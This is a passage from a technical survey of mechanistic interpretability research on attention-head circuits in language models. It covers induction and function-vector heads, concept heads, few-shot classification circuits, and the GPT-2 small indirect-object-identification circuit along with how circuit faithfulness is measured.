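The evidence for the largest model consists of examples. In a French or German translation of an earlier English sentence, one head attended to the earlier words whose meaning should come next. Another head was tested on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category as the current one. Both heads also behaved as induction heads on random tokens, although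 the translation head had a copying score of only 0.20, against 0.89 for a head that copies literally. These examples show that an induction head can do more than repeat text, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports a result that further limits its claim. After the jump, a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model both predicted the 500th token about 0.4 nats better than the 50th. The large model's advantage came mostly within the first ten tokens. So this measure can hardly capture the ability large models became known for, learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

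### Changing the training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested the link between training and induction heads by changing what models read. They used four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, and estimated how much each training sample $z$ contributed to a chosen head:

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{T}\,\hat{H}^{-1}\,\nabla f$$

Here $L(z)$ is the loss on the sample, $f$ measures how well the head does induction, and $\hat{H}$ approximates the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. All derivatives are with respect to the head's weights. Roughly, a sample scores highly if a training step on it would make the head better at induction.

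The researchers then retrained the models. When they blocked learning from the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, induction heads formed later. When they duplicated those samples, the heads formed sooner. Doing the same to random samples made little difference. The influential samples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, database rows, and repeated nonsense strings such as "Aczg".

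Such text affects how quickly induction heads form more than the final outcome. The models eventually reached similar induction scores, and the scores still rose noticeably when learning from 95% of samples was randomly blocked.

Chen and colleagues also report that in-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads. They regard this as direct causal evidence for the 2022 hypothesis, but that overstates the result, because their intervention changes the training data, and repetitive text could also improve in-context learning through other parts of the model. The retrained models are also tiny.

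### Function-vector heads and few-shot learning

In few-shot learning, a prompt shows several examples of a task, such as words with their antonyms, and the model must answer a new case. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose outputs help to specify the task. Adding the sum of these outputs, called a function vector, to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. In the open model GPT-J, the most important of these heads attended to the answers in the examples. Some were induction heads, but others did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

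Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head for induction by its attention on repeated random tokens. To obtain its function-vector score, they first averaged its output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts' examples so that the prompts no longer showed the task, inserted the average output as the model processed them, and measured how far the model's score for the right answer recovered.

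In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score shared no heads. In the others, they overlapped by 5–15%. The two properties are still related, since in most models a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high for function vectors. Removing the best induction heads therefore removes some function-vector heads too, which may explain why earlier ablations made induction heads look essential to few-shot learning.

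Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and vice versa. They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads lowered it much more. In the smallest model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

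By contrast, the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, depended more on induction heads in models above 345 million parameters, although by a smaller margin in larger models. The 2022 results and these are largely compatible because they concern different abilities, both called in-context learning.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the researchers selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Scoring heads on some tasks and testing them on others reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The experiment shows that larger models can do few-shot tasks without most of the heads that copy random tokens. It doesn't show how function-vector heads find and combine the information in the examples.

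Function-vector heads may start out as induction heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, which fits this idea. But they did not test whether function-vector heads still develop when induction heads are prevented from forming, so the dependence remains a conjecture.

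### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Translation is hard to explain as token-by-token copying, since a word and its translation may have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B for heads that copy whole words.

The word "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers put it after a run of random tokens, repeated the run, and ended the prompt with "w". In a corrupted version, they replaced the whole first half, so nothing in the prompt pointed to "waxwing". They then patched one head's output from the original prompt into the corrupted one, at the position just before the final "w", and measured how much more likely "ax" became. For this to raise the probability of "ax", the head must already have carried information about "ax" one step before the model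 needed it. For ordinary token copying, the researchers used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

The two tests picked out largely different heads. Token heads attended to the token to be copied next. The others, which Feucht and colleagues call concept heads, attended to the word's last token, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning. Concept heads do not simply copy several tokens in advance, since the largest effect on the second token was at most a third as strong when random tokens replaced the word.

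The researchers then gave the models lists of ten words followed by their counterparts, and removed the top heads of each kind. The results for Llama-2-7B were as follows.

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Largely unaffected | Damaged |

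The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. When 32 token heads were ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Under the same conditions, Llama-3-8B was asked to copy a Python loop and wrote an equivalent one-line expression. The separation between the two routes was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and weaker for single-token words.

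The concept heads copy information that does not depend on language. The researchers took the outputs of 80 such heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian, and put them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching function-vector heads instead changed the output language but kept the word. In this task, concept heads supply the content and function-vector heads supply the operation. The division is not complete, since in both Llama models the strongest concept head is also the strongest function-vector head.

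### How stable the circuit for literal copying is

Even literal copying might use different circuits for different inputs. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each sequence had five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model then had to predict the target. All the words in a sequence came from the same frequency band in the training data, except in a control condition, where they came from all bands in proportion to their frequency.

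An automated method went through the connections between components one by one, removing each if doing so changed the model's output by less than a set threshold. Three runs per model in each of five conditions gave 75 circuits in total. The circuits were sparse. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuit used to set the threshold kept 2.6% of 80,581 connections. The circuits also looked different in each frequency band, and those for rare words were larger.

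The differences between the bands' circuits had no detectable function. Connections found for only one band also helped with words from the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Two runs on the same band could also give different circuits. Since several routes can carry the same information, the search has to keep some and discard others, and small changes in the input can alter which ones it keeps. The same procedure detected the difference in small transformers trained to follow two different rules, so the negative result isn't just a failure of the method.

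Different circuit diagrams are therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits overstates their accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections. Their conclusion covers only connections between components, so models might still treat rare and common words differently at particular positions or within a single head.

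### Matching on a class

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B use the examples in a few-shot prompt to produce an answer. The prompts label short sentences with arbitrary words, such as "bar" for bad restaurant visits and "foo" for pleasant evenings, and the model must label a new sentence. The paper scores each answer by its margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

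Two experiments show how Qwen3-4B stores the examples in a prompt. In the first, swapping the labels throughout the prompt reversed the model's preference, and patching only the *values* at the label tokens in layers 21–29 reproduced 86% of this change. In the second, the labels stayed the same, but one example's sentence was replaced with one from the other class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, of which the *keys* at the label tokens in the same layers accounted for 2.35. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats.

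Each label token holds both the label, which later heads can copy, and the class of the sentence before it, which they can match. About twenty heads in the middle layers write that class into the label token's residual stream. About ninety later heads, the readers, compare it with the class of the new sentence and copy the labels whose stored class matches. This circuit has the same structure as the two-head induction circuit, but it matches a sentence's class instead of the previous token and uses many heads for each step instead of one.

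A match alone is not enough to start the copying. If no label has occurred twice, Qwen's readers put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt, as induction heads in small models do when they find no match. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class and 96% of the time with six. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in the early layers provide part of the signal that some label has repeated.

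These results suggest that "induction head" still works well as the name of a scheme, but is less useful outside literal copying as a label for heads that score highly on repeated random tokens. Gao and Gao traced both steps of the scheme, recording and matching, for classes. For concept heads, Feucht and colleagues showed where the heads attend and what they copy, but not how they find the match. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sixteen heads with the highest scores on repeated random tokens keep the attention of readers in the middle layers on the first token. Removing those sixteen heads raised the margin by about a nat.

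### Whether few-shot learning uses a sparse circuit

Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they had identified in Qwen3-4B were enough. They kept 79 of its 1,152 heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its output on another prompt that had the same pair of labels. They report that this preserved about 60% of the margin, which matches their result with rare words as labels (0.67 of 1.14 nats), but with labels like "foo" and "bar" it preserved closer to half (0.27 of 0.55 nats). Keeping a random set of about the same size preserved almost none of the margin.

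The test replaced outputs only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. The whole model still ran at every other position, including the label tokens where it stores the examples. The test therefore shows that these heads can read the stored information, but not that they can build it.

A larger set of 189 heads did better than the intact model, raising the margin with rare-word labels to about 2.4 nats, because many of the late heads outside the set lower the logits of labels that other heads promote. Gao and Gao had already identified 24 such heads that lower the logit of the most recently seen label. Removing those 24 nearly tripled the margin but left the model biased towards whichever label came last.

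They conclude that their circuit is complete in the layers where the reading takes place. But the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour, because its margin for the right label is twice the full model's. The 189 heads are enough to favour the right label, but a full account of how strongly the model favours it would also have to include the unidentified components that reduce the margin.

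Which heads belong to the circuit also depends on the labels. The researchers added 110 of the 189 heads after testing meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food". With arbitrary labels, those heads attend in the same way but barely affect the answer.

No single reader is essential. Removing twenty together worsened performance by 0.74 nats, but removing one worsened it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao attribute this to limited output strength, since no head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer. Their test only partly supports this. With rare-word labels, removing seventeen readers worsened performance by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the strength of the remaining three recovered only about half of that, so the seventeen must carry information that the other three lack.

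Some steps do depend on a few heads. In Qwen3-4B, two heads account for 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. Reading the labels is spread across many more heads, and the strongest label-reading head contributes a smaller share in larger models. Removing it reduces the margin by 22% in Qwen3-0.6B and by 15% in Qwen3-8B.

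## The circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2 small

Induction heads predict that a text will repeat itself, but some sentences require a model to avoid the repeated word. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", even though "John" is the name that was repeated. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it. The model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 heads each, and they found 26 heads that together account for most of its ability to do the task.

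The researchers built their prompts from 15 sentence templates, which they filled with random names, places and objects, each one token long. The repeated name came first in some prompts and second in others. Over 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of prompts. Its average probability was only 49%, since many other words can follow "to".

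### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in the tenth layer.

At the second "John", two kinds of heads detect the repetition. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads, using the output of previous-token heads, attend to the token after it, here "went". The previous-token and induction heads form the same circuit as in small attention-only models, but the useful information here is that "John" is a repeat and where it appeared earlier, rather than a prediction that "went" comes next.

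The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) act at the last position, on the word "to". They attend to the second "John" and collect what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output changes the queries of the name mover heads, which also act at "to". The name movers then attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and raise the logit of the name they attend to.

| Heads | Layer and number | Attend from | Attend to | Output enters | Logit difference without them |
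|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | keys of induction heads (K-composition) | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of S-inhibition heads (V-composition) | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | values of S-inhibition heads (V-composition) | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of name movers (Q-composition) | 0.24 |
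| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | logits | 2.11 |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, then did the same to one group inside the circuit. The whole circuit scored 2.62 in this test (about 3.1 in the paper's main one). The preference for "Mary" almost disappears without the S-inhibition heads. Most of it remains without the name movers, because the circuit also contains eight backup heads that can copy names. The remaining two of the 26 heads reduce the preference for the right answer.

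The two links at the end of the chain fit into a pair of formulas. Let $n$ be the part of the residual stream at the second "John" that holds the name itself, and $d$ what the duplicate-token and induction heads have added there. If an S-inhibition head puts all its attention on that position, then, leaving normalisation aside, it writes

$$u = W_{OV}^{\text{inh}}\,(n + d)$$

at the last position. A name mover gives position $j$ the attention score

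$$s_j = (x_{\text{end}} + u)^{T}\, W_{QK}^{\text{mover}}\, x_j$$

up to a constant factor, where $x_{\text{end}}$ is the rest of the stream at "to". Attention inhibition means that $u$ lowers the score of the first "John" relative to that of "Mary". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two names start with equal scores and no other token draws attention, so each gets half. If $u$ lowers the score of "John" by 2, its share falls to 12% and that of "Mary" rises to 88%, although the score of "Mary" has not changed. The name mover can use one copying matrix for every name, because the selection has already happened in its attention pattern.

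V-composition contributed little in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model, but it is necessary in this circuit. Their test with frozen attention patterns would have missed it, because the information that the S-inhibition heads move works by changing a later attention pattern.

### Working back from the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output to find the heads. They paired each prompt with a version that had three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name is repeated and there is no single right answer. They used path patching, a method introduced in this paper, to replace each head's output with its output on the three-name prompt, but only along the route to a chosen destination. They kept all the other heads on that route at their original outputs and recomputed the MLP layers. What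 they call a direct effect can therefore pass through an MLP layer, but not through another head.

Only a few heads had a large effect when the logits were the destination. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 increased it.

The researchers then tested whether the three helpful heads copy the name they attend to. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The more attention a head gave a name, the further its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They also tested copying independently of attention, by taking the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplying it by the head's OV matrix, and converting the result to logits. That name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases for each of the three heads, and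 in under 20% for an average head.

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) replicated the finding with a different test and picked out the same heads. Each pair of prompts differed only in the names. Patching the output of 9.9 alone at the last position from one run into the other restored the whole logit difference (102%). Patching 9.6 restored 32% and 10.0 restored 11%, while 10.7 moved it 54% in the wrong direction. These figures need not add up to 100%, because later heads respond to each patch. The percentages barely changed when the sentence became "After Mary and John arrived at the store, it was John who handed a drink to". Because the prompts in each pair had the same structure, the experiment finds heads that carry a name's identity but can miss those that carry its position.

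Next, Wang and colleagues asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". The values seemed to need no further explanation, since the heads copy whatever they attend to. The keys at "Mary" probably contain little about the task, because "Mary" comes before anything has been repeated. The researchers therefore looked at the queries and found four heads that affected the logit difference through them: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" to the first "John", so the researchers called them S-inhibition heads. On average, these heads put 0.51 of their attention on the second "John".

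Earlier heads affect the S-inhibition heads mostly through their values. From the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and 5.5 and 6.9 attend to the token after the first "John". Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, act through the S-inhibition heads' keys and have less clear attention patterns. The researchers think these three strengthen the signal from the other four.

The last step was to find what the induction heads depend on. Patching their keys at the token after the first "John" showed that they depend on heads 2.2 and 4.11, both previous-token heads. Patching their queries had no significant effect. So the alternative induction circuit, in which a duplicate-token head supplies a position to the query, doesn't seem to operate here, although Olsson and colleagues had reported evidence of it in GPT-2.

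The heads were also tested outside the task, on repeated random tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three at attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five at attending to the token after that copy. Head 0.10, the less clear-cut duplicate-token head, did not show the pattern of attending to earlier copies in this test. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name it attends to the earlier copy.

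All these experiments leave the MLP layers running normally, so the circuit isn't a full account of the computation. Removing the first MLP layer makes the wrong name more likely than the right one. Removing any one of the other eleven has little effect, but removing all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", after the two names are introduced and before John gives something away. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model rated "John" as more likely than "Mary" in 23% of cases. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra length was not the cause. But the model still got most of the prompts that repeated both names right,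 which a rule of discarding every repeated name cannot explain. On these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", and the researchers did not work out how the rest of the circuit responds.

### What the inhibition signal contains

The S-inhibition heads could make the name movers attend less to the name "John" wherever it occurs, or to the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. To separate the two signals, they ran the model on altered prompts and inserted the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those runs into the run on the original prompt.

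- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave" keeps the repeated name but reverses its position.
- "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave" keeps the position but makes the repeated name irrelevant to the original prompt.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave" reverses both.

Combining these changes gives six conditions, with the following average logit differences.

| Repeated name in the signal | Original position | Reversed position |
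|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects nearly add. Let $P$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let $T$ be 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

with an average error of 7% of the original difference. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as identity. If the position is wrong, the model prefers "John" even when the token signal is right. With both reversed, it prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The two signals also account for the full average gap between the name movers' attention to the right name and to the repeated one. All six measured values lie above the formula's, by 0.28 on average, which points to a small preference for the right name that doesn't depend on either signal. *MIB* (2025),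 a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same two signals to test whether a method can locate separate variables inside a model.

The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Patching their outputs from prompts with the position altered reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching them from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. The token signal must therefore come from somewhere else, most likely the second "John" itself, since the name is already in the residual stream where the S-inhibition heads attend (the $n$ in the formula for $u$).

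The meaning of "position" is less clear. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening, the logit difference barely changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after), so the signal can't be the token's absolute position. They expected it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of the name. A later paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), instead describes it as one of two instructions, to avoid the first name or to avoid the second.

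In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. They removed these directions one at a time in layer 5 and found three that mattered for the task. All three responded to repeated tokens that had earlier appeared just before or after the word "and".

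They then tested this without the autoencoder. At the second "John", they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6, where the induction heads are, with outputs from another prompt. In one version, that prompt had different names, a longer opening, and extra words between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the repeated name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting the outputs to zero. In the other version, the only change to the prompt was "alongside" in place of "and", and the model kept 43%. The outputs of these layers therefore depend heavily on "and" and little on the distance between the names.

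An induction head normally attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of a repeated token and copies it. If the repeated name is "John", the copied token is "and" in a prompt that begins "When John and Mary went", but "went" in one that begins "When Mary and John went". The copied token therefore records whether the repeated name came before "and". *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes this route for a prompt in which John comes first. The induction step retrieves the information that "and" followed "John", and the name movers use it to attend to the name after "and".

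*InversionView* (2024) also supports this reading. Its method trains a second model to generate other sentences that would give a head nearly the same output. For head 5.5, the generated sentences had different names, but the earlier occurrence of the current name was always the first name in the sentence. In one of them, the repeated name came at the end, much further from its first occurrence, and the head's output was still almost the same. The second model was trained only on sentences of this kind, so the method can't show what the head might encode about other text.

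The duplicate-token heads may encode position differently. Kissane and colleagues did not alter the layers that contain them, and a first-layer head such as 0.1 can read only a token and its position number, so it has no information about what stood next to an earlier "John".

### Heads that work against the answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign of each head's OV matrix reversed. The attended name was then among the top five tokens 98% of the time, against 12% for an average head. Removing both heads raised the circuit's logit difference from 2.62 to 4.07. The authors suggest that such heads hedge the model's prediction, which reduces the loss when the prediction is wrong. (On ordinary text, 10.7 suppresses tokens that the model is about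 to repeat.)

The S-inhibition heads and the negative name movers both inhibit, but at different points in the algorithm. The S-inhibition heads change where later heads attend, which helps the model predict "Mary". The negative name movers suppress the output the model already favors, which is usually "Mary", the right answer.

### Backup name movers

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from the full model, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. When they repeated the first path-patching experiment on the damaged model, they found other heads doing the copying. They selected the eight strongest that did not already belong to another group and called them backup name movers.

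These eight heads behave in different ways. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against the right answer. The name "backup" also fits 9.0 and 9.7 less well than the others. They are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and before 10.0, so removing those three name movers can't change their outputs. Their effect on the result can grow only because of changes later in the model.

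The negative name movers are also part of the compensation. After the removal, they lowered the right answer less, and head 10.7 even raised it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) separates the effects of the backup and negative heads. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes backup heads attend less to the name and negative heads attend more to it. Removing that output reverses both shifts, so backup heads copy the name more and negative heads suppress it less, which raises the logit difference.

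Researchers have proposed several explanations for why the model has backup heads. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Rushing and Nanda propose that the backup heads can always copy names, but that the name movers normally remove the signal that would trigger them. On this account, removing the name movers leaves that signal in the residual stream for the backup heads to read.

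Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They recorded the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 on a prompt and on the same prompt with its two names exchanged, and then moved these outputs from one value to the other in steps. For each later head $r$, they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the right answer at each step and fitted a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

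$\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway, and −1 when the outputs are fully exchanged. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means the head contributes less as 9.6 and 9.9 favour the right name more strongly. On this view, the head already counteracts the name movers in the intact model, and ablation only removes the output it was counteracting.

Of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11, seven fitted the line with a slope clearly different from zero, and all seven slopes were negative. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by a backup head, 11.2, at −0.13. Head 10.0, one of the three name movers, also had a small negative slope, so the difference between main and backup heads is partly a matter of degree. Head 11.10's results followed a curve at first, but a straight line fitted them well once the researchers also controlled 10.7, because 11.10 depends on the name movers largely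 through 10.7.

Although ten heads are a small sample, the slopes also suggest Q-composition, with the name movers changing where later heads attend. The size of a head's slope rose with how strongly its query weights read what the name movers write (a rank correlation of 0.82). There was no such relation for keys or values.

The experiment explains the negative heads better than the backups. Heads 10.1 and 10.6, which Wang and colleagues thought most resembled name movers, had slopes indistinguishable from zero (under an alternative version of the measure, all ten heads passed). The intervention may explain the flat slopes, because halfway between the two outputs the name movers still write something like half of "Mary" and half of "John". The average output Wang and colleagues used for their ablation does not favour either name. If a backup head responds to whether some name has already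 been copied to the last position, only the ablation would show it.

### The task in smaller and larger models

The task itself does not require such a long chain. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on sequences of three names, with one name appearing twice, followed by a marker. At the marker, the model had to give the name that appeared only once. A one-layer model with two heads reached perfect accuracy, while one with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half.

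One of the two heads attends to both opening names and writes roughly their sum. The other attends to the name that occurs once and to the last occurrence of the repeated name, and writes roughly the first minus the second. If $m$ and $j$ are the directions for "Mary" and "John", and "John" is the repeated name, the two outputs add up to roughly $(m + j) + (m - j) = 2m$, so "John" approximately cancels.

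Adhikari suggests that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than a task requires because those models must perform many tasks. The experiment fits that idea but tests it only weakly, because every name stood in a fixed position and the training data contained all 60 possible sequences. The tiny model never had to find a repeated name in unfamiliar text, as GPT-2 small must do at varying distances and in varying sentences.

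In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found a similarly small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later found the same sequence of duplicate detection, inhibition and copying in that model. Its one active negative mover head, 19.1, may help the right answer by lowering the logit of the repeated name specifically. The paper also argues that inhibition and copying apply beyond the name task. Mover heads can copy any of several candidates in a text, and inhibition heads rule out the wrong ones.

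## Later tests of the name circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts with three names, none repeated. They computed a separate average for each template and token position. Later researchers have varied the replacements, the prompts and the measure, and have tracked the same behaviour through training.

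### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ runs normally, and let $F(M)$ be the full model's average, which is 3.56. A circuit is *faithful* if the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. The 26-head circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task, each of which gives a logit difference of 3 on its own, and that together they also give 3. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. The omission shows up only when the researcher removes that circuit from the full model and the logit difference stays at 3. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit *complete* if

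$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike when they lose the same heads.

A circuit is *minimal* if it contains no unnecessary heads. Since one head can cover for another, the researchers first remove a set $K$ of other heads and then measure the effect of removing head $v$ as well:

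$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Each head must change the result for at least one choice of $K$. All 26 heads did so by at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, or about 0.04. This is a low threshold, and some heads were only slightly above it.

The circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could try only a few. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximize the difference found sets where the difference reached 3.09. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers did not work out why they produced such large differences.

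They also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete, but the head-by-head search found similarly large differences for both circuits.

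### How the score depends on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier circuit studies used the same procedure. They then rescored the name circuit, changing one procedural choice at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the name circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace connections instead of whole heads | Higher |
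| Use outputs from individual three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower, though not clearly so for connections |
| Ignore the token positions specified for each head | Lower |
| Take the averages over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when the right name comes first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

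The first change matters because the proposed circuit specifies connections between heads. Keeping whole heads lets each one influence every later head in the circuit, including those it has no proposed link to. When Miller and colleagues kept only the proposed connections, at the proposed token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Something the circuit omits must therefore reduce this effect in the full model.

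In an invented example, the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 0.5 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which keeps near-ties like the second prompt from dominating the result but hides how much prompts differ. On individual prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Near-ties can produce such extremes, but the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit misses the model by a wide margin on many prompts even though it matches on average.

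The effect of name order has since appeared in automatically discovered circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives scores for circuits that keep 5% of GPT-2's connections. A circuit found on prompts with the right name first scored −0.12 on such prompts and 0.20 on prompts with the repeated name first. A circuit found on the second kind of prompt scored −0.25 and 0.12, respectively. Both circuits therefore did better when the repeated name came first. But circuits with scores this low barely perform the task, so they are weak evidence about whether the two orders require different mechanisms.

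The choice of replacement can change what the test measures. Replacing outputs with their average over three-name prompts keeps the information that a name should come next, so the test covers only the choice between names. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name.

Miller and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny transformers compiled from a program, whose correct circuit is known. One transformer computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections only carries token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing the connection's output with its output from another prompt preserves this information, so the connection does not count as part of the circuit under that test. It does count when the replacement is zeros, because they destroy the information. When the researchers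 defined the correct circuit using the same replacement as the search methods, all three methods they tried recovered it perfectly. They conclude that defining a circuit requires specifying the replacement and the measure as well as the prompts.

### Attempts to improve the tests

Newer work often uses a normalised score, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines as

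$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

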